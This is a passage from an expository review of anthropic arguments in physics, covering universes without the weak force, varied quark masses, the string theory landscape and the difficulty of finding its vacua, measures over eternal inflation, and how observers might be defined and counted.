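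Recent work in string theory still uses the older window. *Particle Theory and Theoretical Cosmology* (2025) and *String phenomenology from the landscape* (2026) both reject universes with a weak scale more than about four times ours. They also reject universes where it is too small (below about half of ours in the 2025 paper), on the expectation that these would contain only neutrons. Agrawal and colleagues, however, saw "no clear reason" why universes with a smaller weak scale should be lifeless.

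All these limits on the weak scale depend on keeping the couplings fixed. *Nuclear Astrophysics of Worlds in the String Landscape* defends that choice by supposing we live in a "friendly" part of the landscape, where the weak scale and Λ vary but the other parameters barely vary. It acknowledges that a comprehensive survey would have to include the other parameters too.

### A universe without the weak force

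In *A Universe Without Weak Interactions*, Harnik, Kribs and Perez let the couplings change too. They raised the weak scale to the Planck scale, which in effect removes the weak force. They reduced the couplings of the electron and the up, down and strange quarks to between 10⁻²² and 10⁻¹⁹ so that these particles keep their ordinary masses. Gravity, electromagnetism, the strong force and the total density of matter stay the same, so chemistry and nuclear binding are almost exactly like ours. They called a universe habitable if nuclei form in the Big Bang, galaxies and stars follow, some stars burn for billions of years, and heavy elements can form and spread.

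Removing the weak force would create two problems. The reactions that supply most of the Sun's energy begin when two protons fuse into a deuteron, which requires the weak force to turn one of them into a neutron. Neutrons would also no longer decay, so the early universe would have about as many neutrons as protons. At our universe's density, nearly all of them would end up in helium, leaving very little hydrogen for water or for stars to burn.

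Harnik and colleagues solve both problems by cutting the number of protons and neutrons per photon by a factor of about 100. Nuclei then form later, at a lower temperature, where electric repulsion slows the fusion of deuterium into helium. The resulting gas is about three parts hydrogen to one part helium by mass, as in our universe, but a quarter of the hydrogen is deuterium. Stars can fuse a proton with a deuteron by a reaction that doesn't need the weak force. Because this reaction is fast, a star can burn at a lower temperature, and its lifetime still depends on how much fuel it has and how brightly it shines. In a simulation, a star with 2% of the Sun's mass burned deuterium for about 7 billion years.

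Clavelli and White, in *Problems in a weakless universe*, object that a universe without the weak force would have too little oxygen. Most of our oxygen comes from massive stars that explode after their cores collapse, and these explosions seem to require neutrinos, which interact through the weak force. Without core-collapse explosions, the main source of heavy elements would be type Ia supernovae, in which a white dwarf (the dense remnant of a smaller star) blows up. Each of these makes only 3–8% as much oxygen as a typical core-collapse explosion, and they have been about a fifth as common in galaxies like ours, so the universe would have around a hundredth of our oxygen.

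Clavelli and White also argue that gas 100 times thinner takes about 100 times as long to cool, which would delay the first stars until 10 to 100 billion years after the Big Bang, when Λ may already be pulling matter apart. They add that planets would have no radioactive heat, so volcanoes, which help keep Earth's temperature stable, would die out after about a billion years. They estimate that the problems they raise make life at least 100 times less likely.

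Another gap is baryogenesis, the process that left more matter than antimatter. In our universe the weak force probably contributed to it. Without that force, one kind of quark can't turn into another, so some other process has to supply suitable numbers of each kind. If up, down and strange quarks were equally common, they would all end up in neutral particles, and there would be no atoms. Harnik and colleagues assume similar numbers of up and down quarks and fewer strange ones, and they outline mechanisms that could produce this mixture. This gap doesn't count strongly against their proposal, since nobody knows how baryogenesis worked in our universe either.

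Grohs, Howe and Adams (2018), in *Universes without the Weak Force*, found that nearly all the leftover free neutrons combine with protons to form deuterium as gas clouds contract, before stars form. This can happen even in cold gas because neutrons have no electric charge, so protons don't repel them. The heat from these reactions delays star formation but doesn't prevent it.

Grohs and colleagues also suggest a new source of oxygen. Heavy elements such as iron and nickel would absorb some of the neutrons, leaving the next generation of stars with about 1% free protons. Carbon in those stars could capture two protons and become oxygen-14, which is stable if there is no weak force. They could not say how much oxygen this would make, because the reaction rates still have to be worked out.

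In the original proposal, Harnik and colleagues expected stars like the Sun to last for billions of years by burning helium-3. Grohs and colleagues found multi-billion-year lifetimes only for stars with less than about a tenth of the Sun's mass, and only at the lowest density of protons and neutrons they modeled, about a sixtieth of the density in our universe. At a sixth of our density, the longest-lived stars last a few hundred million years. Their example of a suitable star shines for 8.3 billion years but is steady enough for life for only about 30% of that time, or 2.5 billion years. That is a little over half the time it took for humans to appear on Earth.

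Nearly all the water would be heavy water, which contains deuterium instead of ordinary hydrogen. On Earth, heavy water kills most plants and animals if it replaces half the water in their bodies. Grohs and colleagues reasonably answer that life evolving in heavy water would be adapted to it.

The weakless universe seems less hospitable to life than ours, but nobody has shown that life is impossible there. That is enough to undermine the claim that observers need a small weak scale. *Naturalness* (2022) acknowledges how hard it is to show that a theory of this kind could produce observers, but still finds gaps in the anthropic argument for the weak scale. *A Mini Review of some Dark Matter/BSM Physics and a Bit More* (2025) compares such a universe to another oasis, reachable only by changing many parameters and initial conditions at once.

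Harnik and colleagues also looked for a way around the limit on Λ, but they found no change to the other parameters that would let Λ come near the Planck scale while large structures still formed. The anthropic argument for Λ is therefore considerably stronger than the one for the weak scale.

### Other quark masses

Jaffe, Jenkins and Kimchi (2009), in *Quark Masses*, varied the masses of the three lightest quarks independently. They fixed the electron's mass and adjusted the scale of the strong force so that the particles that make up nuclei kept an average mass of 940 MeV. They called a universe "congenial" if hydrogen and carbon each had at least one stable form. Chemistry depends on the charge of a nucleus, so these forms could contain unfamiliar numbers of neutrons. Where possible, they based binding energies on measurements of similar nuclei in our universe.

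With light up and down quarks, as in our universe, the congenial band is about 29 MeV wide. The up quark can be anything from 22 MeV lighter than the down quark to 7 MeV heavier, and in our universe it is about 2 MeV lighter. Hydrogen loses its last stable form, tritium (one proton and two neutrons), at one edge of the band, and carbon loses its last stable form, carbon-10, at the other. The balance isn't very delicate, since the band is several times wider than the masses of the two quarks.

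Jaffe and colleagues found a second, separate region where the down quark is light and the up and strange quarks are heavier and nearly equal in mass. They are less sure of this region because nuclear forces there would differ in kind from ours. If the only two light quarks have the same charge, carbon is never stable.

The paper also corrects a condition that physicists had used for the stability of nuclei. A nucleus can survive when Q exceeds the binding energy per particle by settling at a lower ratio of neutrons to protons. It falls apart when a decay releases enough energy to eject a proton, which happens once neutrons are about 16 MeV heavier than protons. In Agrawal and colleagues' mass formula, that difference corresponds to a weak scale about six times ours, if binding stays as strong as it is now. A larger weak scale also weakens the binding, so the true limit is lower, and their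 figure of 5 changes little.

These results concern only which nuclei can exist. Jaffe and colleagues deliberately did not consider whether the Big Bang or stars would make them. This is a large omission because the deuteron is unstable in part of the congenial band, and in our universe most nuclei heavier than hydrogen formed through a chain of reactions that included deuterons.

### Stars without deuterium

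Many physicists have assumed that a universe without stable deuterium would contain nothing but hydrogen. Adams and Grohs (2016), in *On the Habitability of Universes without Stable Deuterium*, tested this with estimates and a detailed stellar evolution code. The Big Bang does fail to make heavy elements in their calculation, with helium accounting for only about 10⁻¹⁴ of the mass. But stars still have four ways to produce energy or heavier nuclei:

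- A star without fusion shines by shrinking, as young stars do in our universe. By their simplest estimate, a star like the Sun could do this for about 10 million years, and small stars for longer.
- A star of pure hydrogen above about 5.6 solar masses eventually collapses and explodes, making some heavy elements in the process.
- In a hot enough core, a few unstable deuterons exist at any moment, and some capture a proton before they break up. This resembles the way stars in our universe make carbon by way of unstable beryllium-8.
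- Once a star contains a little carbon, it can use the carbon as a catalyst to turn hydrogen into helium. Heavy elements need to make up only about one part in 10 billion of the star, roughly a thousandth of the share in the most metal-poor stars that astronomers have observed.

The last two processes give stars that behave much like ours, though those that rely on short-lived deuterons are hotter. Losing the deuteron is therefore a much weaker limit than it once seemed. Agrawal and colleagues suggested that the true bound on the weak scale might be as low as 1.4, where the deuteron could break up. These processes don't fully answer that suggestion, because a larger weak scale weakens the other nuclei too. The weak scale at which the deuteron breaks up is also uncertain. *Improved Constraints on the Variation of the Weak Scale* (2024) still reports a sizable uncertainty in how the forces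 between protons and neutrons depend on the quark masses.

### A cold big bang

Aguirre's counterexample changes cosmology instead of particle physics. Our universe has more than a billion photons for every proton or neutron, and a cold big bang has far fewer. Radiation slows the growth of clumps while it dominates the young universe. With less radiation, matter dominates sooner, and stars and galaxies can form earlier from smaller fluctuations. Structures that form earlier can also withstand a larger Λ, as they can when fluctuations are stronger.

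Aguirre varied up to six cosmological parameters together: the number of photons, the number of light particles such as electrons and neutrinos, the amount of dark matter, the curvature of space, Λ and the size of the fluctuations. He kept the laws of particle physics the same. To avoid relying on exotic life, he required a star that contains heavy elements and burns undisturbed for at least 5 billion years, about as long as observers took to appear in our solar system. He concluded that some or all of the parameters could differ from ours by powers of ten without obviously ruling out such stars.

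The possibility of a cold big bang undercuts several arguments that change one parameter at a time. For example, Max Tegmark and Martin Rees explained the size of the primordial fluctuations, about one part in 100,000, by arguing that gas in galaxies could not cool to form stars if the fluctuations were ten times smaller, and that passing stars would disrupt most planetary orbits if they were ten times larger. Both limits assume a hot big bang like ours. However, Schellekens's rule does not give confidence in the cold big bang case, since the six parameters may not be free to vary separately.

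### How much a distant region matters

These studies deal with whether nuclei exist, whether stars make and spread them, and how long the stars last. They don't calculate how many planets form, how often life begins on them, or how often it evolves into observers who can measure a parameter. A 2025 paper in the series *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* varies six constants and adds conditions on planets, such as their size and temperature, but it leaves out universes with different forces or particles.

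A habitable region of parameter space far from ours, such as one where universes contain little carbon, affects a prediction only in proportion to the number of observers it contains. If it has a hundredth as many observers as our region, the prediction for our region barely changes. If it has 100 times as many, only about 1% of observers would measure values like ours, so our measurements count against the theory.

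A second habitable region also weakens Vilenkin's case for a flat prior, which assumes a single narrow range. As Aguirre points out, the prior may be very different in two narrow ranges that are far apart.

A rough calculation for the weakless universe shows how much the result can depend on the assumed distribution of the couplings. If all values of the Higgs mass parameter up to the Planck scale are equally common, only about one universe in 10³⁴ has a value as small as ours, so universes with a Planck-scale value are about 10³⁴ times more common. But a weakless universe like Harnik and colleagues' also needs four couplings that are about 10¹⁷ times smaller than ours. If each coupling is equally likely to fall in any power of ten, over a wide enough range, small couplings are no rarer than ours. Weakless universes then remain about 10³⁴ times more common, and Clavelli and White's factor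 of 100 makes little difference. If each coupling is instead equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the four small couplings together make weakless universes 10⁶⁸ times rarer, so universes like ours are about 10³⁴ times more common.

Jaffe and colleagues suggest learning about this prior from the masses of the heavier quarks in our universe. These masses seem to make no difference to life, so they may be a fair sample of what the underlying theory produces. They span more than two powers of ten, which fits a prior that favors no particular power of ten. If that prior holds for the couplings of the light particles and extends down to 10⁻²², most observers could be in universes without a weak force, and the anthropic explanation of our weak scale would fail. But the sample is only three or four quarks, all with couplings far above 10⁻²², so it is very weak evidence about couplings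 that small.

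## String theory and the calculation over all vacua

Whether most observers live in universes without a weak force depends on how common very small couplings are, and our universe has too few types of quark for us to infer that. String theory might settle the question because it has no adjustable parameters. The masses and couplings in a universe should follow entirely from its vacuum, so a list of all the vacua could replace a guessed prior. Denef and Douglas point out in *Computational complexity of the landscape I* that such a list would also test string theory, because it might contain no vacuum that fits our measurements, and we could derive further predictions from any that did.

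An anthropic prediction needs several more steps, which the table gives in order.

| Step | What physicists can do now |
|---|---|
| 1. List the vacua | Estimate their number and construct some examples approximately |
| 2. Derive the particles and forces of each | Do this for large families of simplified models |
| 3. Compute masses and couplings | Compute some quark masses in a few models |
| 4. Work out nuclei and chemistry | Do this roughly for universes with particles like ours |
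| 5. Decide whether observers arise | Count a proxy such as stars; the definition of an observer is in dispute |
| 6. Weight the results | Choose among rival measures |
| 7. Compare with our values | Do this for a few parameters, such as Λ, with an assumed prior |

Nobody has taken even one realistic vacuum through the first four steps.

### Where the figure of 10⁵⁰⁰ comes from

String theory needs ten dimensions, including time, so six of them must be too small for us to notice. The most studied shapes for these six are Calabi–Yau manifolds. Such a shape can often stretch and bend in hundreds of independent ways. Each way appears in our four dimensions as a field, called a modulus (plural moduli), and the masses of particles depend on the values of the moduli. If nothing fixed these values, the moduli would produce long-range forces that no experiment has found.

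According to *Life at the Interface of Particle Physics and String Theory* (Schellekens, 2013), this problem persisted in string theory until 2000, when Raphael Bousso and Joseph Polchinski showed how fluxes could help. A flux resembles a magnetic field through a hole in the small dimensions. Its strength comes in whole-number units, so it can't fade gradually. Fluxes and moduli together determine the energy of empty space, and each minimum of that energy is a vacuum.

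Bousso and Polchinski's simplified model treats the moduli as fixed. In its simplest form,

Λ = Λ₀ + g₁N₁² + g₂N₂² + … + g_K N_K²,

where Λ₀ is a negative energy that doesn't depend on the fluxes, the N's are whole numbers that give the strength of each flux, and the g's are their energy costs. The number of fluxes, K, depends on how many holes the shape has, and it can reach about 1,000. With 500 fluxes and ten possible values for each, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ combinations.

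The figure goes back to a 2004 estimate by Michael Douglas, and Schellekens remarks that it "is leading a life of its own in the literature." In *Fast Optimization Algorithms and the Cosmological Constant* (2017), Bao, Bousso and colleagues think the figure is probably too low and know of no reliable upper limit. In 2015 Washington Taylor and Yi-Nan Wang estimated that a single geometry could have about 10²⁷²'⁰⁰⁰ flux vacua.

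A landscape this large almost certainly contains values of Λ as small as ours, if positive values are possible at all. Suppose that Λ is spread evenly from minus the Planck density to plus the Planck density. About one vacuum in 10¹²⁰ then has a value as small as ours, which leaves

10⁵⁰⁰ × 10⁻¹²⁰ = 10³⁸⁰ vacua.

Bousso and Polchinski's model gives a similar result. Each vacuum is a point on a K-dimensional grid, and vacua with Λ near zero lie in a thin shell around the origin. In 500 dimensions most of a ball's volume is close to its surface, so the shell holds about 250 times as many points as in the simple estimate.

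Other measurements narrow the list further, but not to one vacuum. In *The Landscape "avant la lettre"* (2006), Schellekens published a translation of a 1998 speech arguing for a large anthropic landscape. In 1998, Schellekens expected existing data to identify our vacuum. In the 2006 introduction, Schellekens explains that this would work only with fewer than about 10⁸⁰ vacua, leaving Λ aside. If the 10³⁸⁰ vacua are also spread evenly over the other parameters, around 10³⁰⁰ of them match everything physicists have measured.

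### Statistics in place of inspection

A computer that checked a billion vacua per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10²⁷ of them. Physicists therefore have to estimate how many vacua have a given property without finding them one by one.

Denef and Douglas give an example of how this could produce a prediction. Suppose that 10¹⁶⁰ vacua match everything we know except Λ, and that in all of them colliders will soon find supersymmetry, a symmetry that gives every known particle a partner. Suppose that another 10¹⁰⁰ vacua match equally well but have no such partners within the colliders' reach. If Λ is evenly spread in both groups, about 10⁴⁰ vacua in the first group also have the right Λ. The expected number in the second group is 10⁻²⁰, so there is almost certainly no such vacuum in that group. String theory would then predict that colliders will soon find supersymmetry,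 and failing to find it would be evidence against the theory.

The argument assumes that Λ is unrelated to the property in question. Denef and Douglas find this plausible for the parameters of the standard model, because particles and fields we can't observe also contribute to Λ, but they are less sure about dark matter.

It also requires the number of vacua to be fairly small. With 10⁵⁰⁰ vacua, a property found in only one of every 10²⁰⁰ would still occur in about 10¹⁸⁰ vacua with a Λ as small as ours. Such a property would still be possible, and we could call its discovery unlikely under a theory only if the theory specified the weight of each vacuum.

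### How hard it is to find a vacuum

Even if physicists knew that 10³⁸⁰ suitable vacua existed, they might not be able to find one. Denef and Douglas illustrate the problem with a toy model in which each of N fields can settle into either of two states, giving 2ᴺ combinations, and Λ is the sum of the fields' energies. A computer that checks a billion combinations per second would take about two weeks for 50 fields, but 10¹⁰⁴ years for 400, which is roughly the minimum number of fields for a Λ as small as ours to be likely.

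This resembles the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a given target. Checking a proposed answer is easy, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly for every list. Computer scientists call a problem NP if a correct answer is quick to check. Subset sum is NP-complete, which means a fast method for it would provide a fast method for every NP problem. Most experts think no such method exists, although nobody has proved it.

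Denef and Douglas proved that finding a vacuum with Λ in a given range is also NP-complete in Bousso and Polchinski's model. They showed how to turn any subset-sum problem into a question about fluxes. Each number on the list becomes the energy that one unit of a particular flux adds, and the target becomes the total flux energy. A flux of zero leaves a number out of the sum, and a flux of 1 or −1 includes it. They adjust the numbers beforehand so that no combination with larger fluxes can reach the target. A fast method for finding vacua would therefore solve subset sum quickly too.

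More realistic models are probably no easier, because the moduli have to settle into a minimum for each choice of fluxes. *Computational complexity of vacua and near-vacua in field and string theory* (Halverson and Ruehle, 2018) shows that finding stable or long-lived vacua involves hard problems nested inside one another, although it is easy to find near-vacua, which only approximately meet the conditions for a vacuum.

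A worst-case result like Denef and Douglas's means that no fast method works for every possible set of energies unless every NP problem has one. Typical sets may be much easier. Bao and colleagues generated a toy landscape with about a billion fields and random energies, and found a vacuum with Λ near 10⁻¹²⁰ of the Planck density in a few hours on one processor. Their method repeatedly replaces the two largest numbers with their difference, so the contributions cancel more and more closely. But it needs an enormous number of fields. With several hundred, the best general methods they cite are much faster than checking every combination, but can still need far more computation than any supercomputer can do.

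The proof also concerns how the difficulty grows as the number of fluxes increases without limit, but string theory may offer only a finite set of cases, with special structure that a clever method could use. A theory can be testable even when some of its solutions are hard to find. For example, physicists test theories of spin glasses, which are disordered magnetic materials, although finding a spin glass's lowest-energy state can also be NP-hard.

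Precision is a more immediate obstacle than search time. To recognize a vacuum with a tiny Λ, physicists would have to know its energy to about 120 digits. Denef and Douglas estimate that physicists would have to calculate even the contribution of the standard model's known particles, at energies up to 1 TeV, to about one part in 10⁶⁰. The usual method adds smaller and smaller corrections, but for the strong force these stop improving the result long before it reaches that accuracy. Denef and Douglas raise the possibility that physicists will one day be convinced that string theory describes our universe without ever being able to identify our vacuum.

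### Whether string theory allows a positive Λ

The count of 10³⁸⁰ also assumes that string theory has vacua with positive Λ, called de Sitter vacua. In 2003, Shamit Kachru, Renata Kallosh, Andrei Linde and Sandip Trivedi proposed a way to build them, known as KKLT. First, fluxes and quantum effects hold all the moduli in place, which gives a vacuum with negative Λ. Then an anti-D3-brane is added, an object whose energy raises Λ. Too little energy leaves Λ negative and too much makes the small dimensions expand without limit, but an amount in between can give a long-lived vacuum with positive Λ.

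The brane's energy is normally far too large. KKLT therefore put the brane at the end of a throat, a long, narrow part of the small dimensions where gravity greatly reduces the brane's energy. The throat has to reduce it by just the right amount.

McAllister, Moritz and colleagues (2024), in *Candidate de Sitter Vacua*, were the first to combine all these ingredients in explicit examples. They built 33,371 models, each with a suitable throat and a single anti-D3-brane, and five of them had vacua with positive Λ. These results hold only at leading order, and they leave out several effects, including some corrections to the brane's energy and a possible rule against odd numbers of flux units. *Brief overview of Candidate de Sitter Vacua* (2025) acknowledges that the examples do not prove that such vacua exist in string theory.

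The candidates are also very different from our universe. A table in *TASI Lectures on de Sitter Vacua* (2025) lists two of them with Λ of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ and 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ in Planck units, more than 10¹⁰⁰ times our value. It also lists a vacuum with a Λ of −1.68 × 10⁻¹⁴⁴, which is much closer to zero than ours but has the wrong sign, and that vacuum has exact supersymmetry. Explicit constructions can therefore produce very small values of Λ, though so far only negative ones.

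Critics doubt that the neglected corrections are small. Junghans (2026), in *Control Problem of de Sitter Vacua with T-brane Uplift*, notes that the explicit KKLT examples avoid some earlier objections, but only because a region of the small dimensions is so tiny that corrections to the brane's energy are out of control. Junghans also examined about 600 models that instead raise Λ with arrangements of branes called T-branes. Certain corrections in these models should be small if a particular quantity is well below 1, but in every model it was about 1 or larger.

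As Junghans says, this doesn't prove that the vacua don't exist, because the corrections could be small for some other reason. *Dark energy from string theory* (2026) describes a similar dispute over other constructions, in which physicists have answered some doubts but have yet to estimate several corrections. The repeated failures are a good reason to distrust particular examples, but they are weaker evidence about the whole landscape, since physicists can calculate reliably only where the extra dimensions are fairly large and strings interact weakly.

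If string theory has no vacua with positive Λ, it cannot provide the multiverse that Weinberg's argument requires. The energy that speeds up cosmic expansion would then have to change with time, as some recent measurements suggest it does. Finding that it changes would mean that the anthropic calculations were explanations of a constant that our universe doesn't have, but it would not by itself show that positive-Λ vacua are impossible.

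### From a vacuum to quark masses

The second step, deriving the particles and forces, is often easier than finding a complete vacuum. In many models, the number of families of particles depends only on how the small dimensions and the fields on them are connected, so physicists can compute it without knowing the exact shape. This has let them compile large databases of models with three families, as in the standard model. Searching more widely takes a lot of computer time. Denef and Douglas cite a survey of about 10⁸ models that took 400,000 hours of computer time, and a survey with one measure of the problem's size doubled would have taken an estimated 10⁸ years.

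Particle masses depend on the exact shape of the small dimensions. Each particle corresponds to a wave spread over these dimensions, and its coupling to the Higgs field depends on how much the waves overlap. Calculating this requires the distances between points on a Calabi–Yau manifold, for which no one has a usable formula. In *Computation of Quark Masses from String Theory* (2024), Constantin, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate the distances and the waves. They estimated that the resulting couplings were within 10% of the exact answer.

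The model's quark masses were unrealistic. The up quark and the heavier charm and top quarks get their masses in the same way, and in this model one of the three had no mass. The other two had equal masses for one set of shapes, and for another set one was 1.78 times heavier than the other. At the very high energies where the model applies, the top quark should be 200 to 350 times heavier than the charm quark. *Machine Learning for Calabi–Yau Geometry and Heterotic Compactification* (2026) treats the work as a demonstration of the method and leaves realistic masses to later research.

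Chervonyi, Ruehle and Tomasev (2026), in *From Top to Bottom*, came much closer. They searched databases of 63,325 and 2,112 models for ones that could give mass to all three of these quarks at leading order, and only one passed every test. They adjusted its shape and obtained realistic masses for the top, charm, up and bottom quarks, which span five powers of ten. They expect further changes to the model to give mass to the down and strange quarks, which still had none.

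This shows that string theory can produce such a wide range of masses, but not that it predicts them, because the researchers looked for shapes that gave the right answer. A full calculation would also have to show that the moduli settle at one of those shapes and that Λ is small and positive there. Approximations can also easily mislead. In an earlier part of the same work, a search in Constantin and colleagues' model found a shape that seemed to make the top quark 220 times heavier than the charm quark, but without the approximation the ratio was only 2.1.

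Calculating whether stars make plenty of both carbon and oxygen requires knowing the masses of the light quarks, including the down quark, to better than 10%. The calculation is much harder for vacua with different forces. Schellekens wrote in 2006 that nobody could estimate what share of possible theories allows life, because that would mean redoing cosmology, stellar evolution, nuclear physics, chemistry and biology for each one. He could say only that the share lies between 10⁻⁸⁰ and 1, and probably far from both.

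### Why infinite universes make counting ambiguous

Even if physicists could complete all these steps, they would still have to decide how much weight to give each vacuum. In the usual account, a region with a large positive Λ expands so fast that the bubbles forming inside it never fill it. This process, called eternal inflation, never stops, so it makes infinitely many universes of every kind it can reach.

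The ratio between the sizes of two infinite collections depends on the order of counting. If we count the whole numbers in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, …, half of them are even. If we instead count two odd numbers before each even one, as in 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, …, every whole number still appears exactly once, but only about a third of the numbers counted so far are even, however long the count continues.

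Unlike whole numbers, universes in a multiverse have no familiar order, because relativity provides no single clock for all of them. Physicists therefore have to choose a measure, and different measures can give very different probabilities from the same list of vacua. Janssen describes this measure problem as unsolved.

### Three measures and the evidence against them

The simplest measure starts clocks throughout some initial region, counts every observer who appears before a certain time, and then moves that time later and later. This leads to the youngness paradox. Suppose the fastest-growing regions expand by a factor of e (about 2.7) in each direction every 10⁻³⁷ seconds. Their volume then grows by a factor of more than 10 to the power 10³⁷ each second, and so does the number of new universes. At any given time, universes of a given age therefore outnumber those one second older by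 that factor.

Almost all observers would therefore live in the youngest universes that could hold them. Even if only one civilization in 10¹⁰⁰ could evolve a year earlier than usual, those early civilizations would vastly outnumber the rest. We appeared 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, on a planet that had already existed for more than 4 billion years, with no sign that we evolved unusually early. If we assume that we are typical, this is strong evidence against the measure.

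The scale-factor measure stops counting observers after space has expanded by a certain factor, rather than after a certain time. Fast-growing regions reach the limit sooner, so they lose most of their advantage. At our universe's present rate of expansion, observers who appear a billion years later than others get only about 20% less weight.

The causal patch, which Barnes and colleagues tried for Λ, avoids counting the whole multiverse. It follows one path through spacetime as the vacuum around it decays into others, and ignores everything that could never send a signal to that path. Bao and colleagues describe this local view and the view of the whole multiverse as largely equivalent descriptions of the same process. Rapid growth outside the patch does not affect its probabilities, so it also avoids the youngness paradox. But its results can depend on the vacuum in which the path begins,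 so it needs a separate theory of initial conditions.

Both of these measures can imply that a typical observer is a Boltzmann brain, which is a brain formed by random fluctuations. Space with a positive Λ has a tiny temperature even when it is empty. As Janssen explains, fluctuations will therefore occasionally produce a brain, complete with false memories of a life in a large world full of people. This is extraordinarily rare, but an empty universe that lasts forever would produce infinitely many such brains, compared with the roughly 120 billion people who have lived so far. If we were such brains, we would have no reason to trust the astronomical evidence that led to the theory.

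The measures escape this result if universes decay before many such brains form. A rough calculation for a one-kilogram brain in our universe gives a waiting time of around e to the power 10⁶⁹ years, which leaves plenty of time for our universe to decay first. However, every vacuum that can produce these brains has to decay soon enough, and nobody has shown that all of them do.

The causal patch also has a problem with negative Λ. The calculations in which it favored a Λ like ours included only positive values, and much more matter stays inside the patch when Λ is negative. In 2009 Michael Salem calculated for a closely related measure that more than 99% of observers in galaxies like ours would find a lower Λ than we do, and that most would find a negative one.

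Rejecting measures that fail such tests is reasonable, but it makes any later success weaker evidence. If physicists keep only the measures that give acceptable answers, agreement with our value of Λ is partly due to that choice.

A measure can also give a definite answer that nobody can calculate. Some theories of the early universe give each vacuum a weight of about exp(c/Λ), where c is a constant. This weighting overwhelmingly favors the vacuum with the smallest positive Λ. *Understanding the landscape* reports an argument that even a quantum computer could not find that vacuum in a reasonable time.

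### The sign of Λ

Some predictions might not depend much on the measure. A universe that forms as a bubble should have negatively curved space, in which the angles of a large triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. Ellis and Smolin (2009), in *The weak anthropic principle and the landscape of string theory*, note that a clear measurement of positive curvature could rule out most versions of the landscape. They doubt this will settle the matter soon, because space is so close to flat.

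Ellis and Smolin instead propose a test based on the sign of Λ. Evidence at the time suggested that string theory has infinitely many vacua with negative Λ but only finitely many with a positive Λ small enough for life. They assume that a slightly negative Λ is not infinitely worse for life than a slightly positive one, and that the other properties of a life-permitting universe change its weight only within fixed limits. The probability of a positive Λ is then a finite sum divided by an infinite one, which is zero. Since our Λ is positive, either the string landscape or the anthropic reasoning must be wrong.

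They acknowledge that the numbers could change. If both sets of vacua are finite, or both infinite, there may be no firm prediction. Many of the negative-Λ vacua might also be unable to support life, which could leave only finitely many to count. Junghans mentions continuing evidence for unlimited series of negative-Λ vacua in one version of string theory, but does not say that infinitely many of them could hold observers.

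The assumption about weights is the weakest part of the argument. Infinitely many vacua can't all have probabilities above some fixed positive minimum, because the probabilities must add up to one. If a measure gives the negative-Λ vacua probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, these add up to only one half, and a positive Λ is not surprising. The argument would refute the landscape only under a measure that favors some vacua less strongly, and physicists have not agreed on a measure.

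## Defining and counting observers without Earth's chemistry

Ellis and Smolin's argument about the sign of Λ depends on how many vacua with negative Λ can contain observers. Even a complete list of vacua would not provide that number, because physicists have no way to recognize observers in a universe that may lack carbon, water or stars. Biologists recognize life by comparing it with organisms on Earth, and that comparison fails where the particles and forces are different.

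A usable definition of an observer must meet three requirements. Unlike Barrow and Tipler's weak principle, it must not presuppose our biology. We must be able to apply it using only a universe's physical parameters, because we can't observe other universes. And it must be correct for the one case we know, observers on a planet near a star about 14 billion years after the Big Bang.

It is hard to define observers without reference to biology and still be able to count them. Schellekens imagines a universe with only electromagnetic forces and a few kinds of charged particles, in which clouds of hydrogen and helium somehow become intelligent. A definition that ignores biology should include these clouds, but nobody can calculate whether they would ever think. They would also have little to explain, because their universe would stay much the same over a huge range of parameter values. If most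 observers were like them, a typical observer would not find the apparent fine-tuning that we do.

### Definitions of life and of observers

NASA's working definition of life, as quoted in *Defining Lyfe in the Universe*, is "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution." The physicist Marcelo Gleiser uses almost the same definition in *Drake Equation for the Multiverse* (2010). NASA's definition requires chemistry but doesn't mention carbon. *Defining Lyfe in the Universe* compares a search based on it to aiming only at the bullseye in darts, since a broader class of lifelike systems may be far more common. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* reports a similar concern from the chemist Steven Benner, who thinks the definition already contains a theory of life and so limits what astrobiologists look for. Benner considers a more general ability to be universal: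 using free energy (energy available to do work) to turn matter outside the organism into matter inside it.

The philosopher Carol Cleland and the astrobiologist Christopher Chyba think it is too early to define life. In a passage quoted in a University of Colorado article, they compare the task to defining water in the 16th century, when people could list water's properties but, without a theory of molecules, could not know what made something water. Biology likewise needs a general theory of living systems before it can define life well. Cleland and Chyba (2002) also describe an experiment on the Viking landers, which looked for life on Mars in 1976. The head of the biology team later wrote that, without data from the other experiments, scientists would almost certainly have taken this experiment's results as evidence of life. Many scientists instead attributed the results to oxidizing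 chemicals on the Martian surface.

*Life's Mechanism* replies that having only one example of life does not rule out a general theory, because Darwin and Wallace also had only life on Earth to study. This is a fair reply about how organisms work, but natural selection explains what happens once something can reproduce and vary. An anthropic calculation also requires knowing which physical conditions allow such things to arise.

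*Anthropics and Myopics* (Maor, Krauss and Starkman, 2007) defines intelligent life as anything able to measure Λ and wonder about its value, or in other words any organism that produces scientists. This definition suits the question well because a prediction about Λ concerns only those who can measure it, and it assumes nothing about their bodies. However, nobody can work out from particle masses how often scientists appear.

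### Counting something else instead

Cleland and Chyba's objection is a smaller problem for a proxy, such as the number of stars, than for a definition, because a proxy only has to be proportional, on average, to the number of observers. But checking a proxy requires counting observers in more than one place, and so far they have been counted only on Earth.

In *Predicting the Cosmological Constant from the Causal Entropic Principle*, Bousso, Harnik and colleagues calculated the Λ that observers should expect if the number of observers is proportional to the share of matter in galaxies above a minimum mass. Lowering that minimum raises the predicted Λ, as Martel and colleagues found.

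| Smallest galaxy that can hold observers (solar masses) | Predicted median Λ, relative to ours |
|---|---|
| 10⁷ | Nearly 1,000 |
| 10⁹ | More than 100 |
| 10¹² | 22 |

Bousso and colleagues found no compelling argument for the last choice, which agrees best with the value we observe. They also object to counting observers per baryon (baryons are protons, neutrons and similar particles), because a universe with different physics might not contain baryons. Counting per photon can give a different answer, because the ratio of photons to baryons may vary between universes.

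A count also depends on when someone makes it. Starkman and Trotta, in *Why anthropic reasoning cannot predict Λ*, point out that the density of galaxies changes with time, and that counting galaxies treats one that lasts a billion years the same as one that lasts trillions. *Limitations of anthropic predictions for the cosmological constant Λ* (2008) considers a count made in the infinite future. The number of observers in any universe with a nonzero Λ falls to zero as time goes to infinity, so this count gives every such universe a weight of zero. Counting everyone who ever lives avoids this particular problem.

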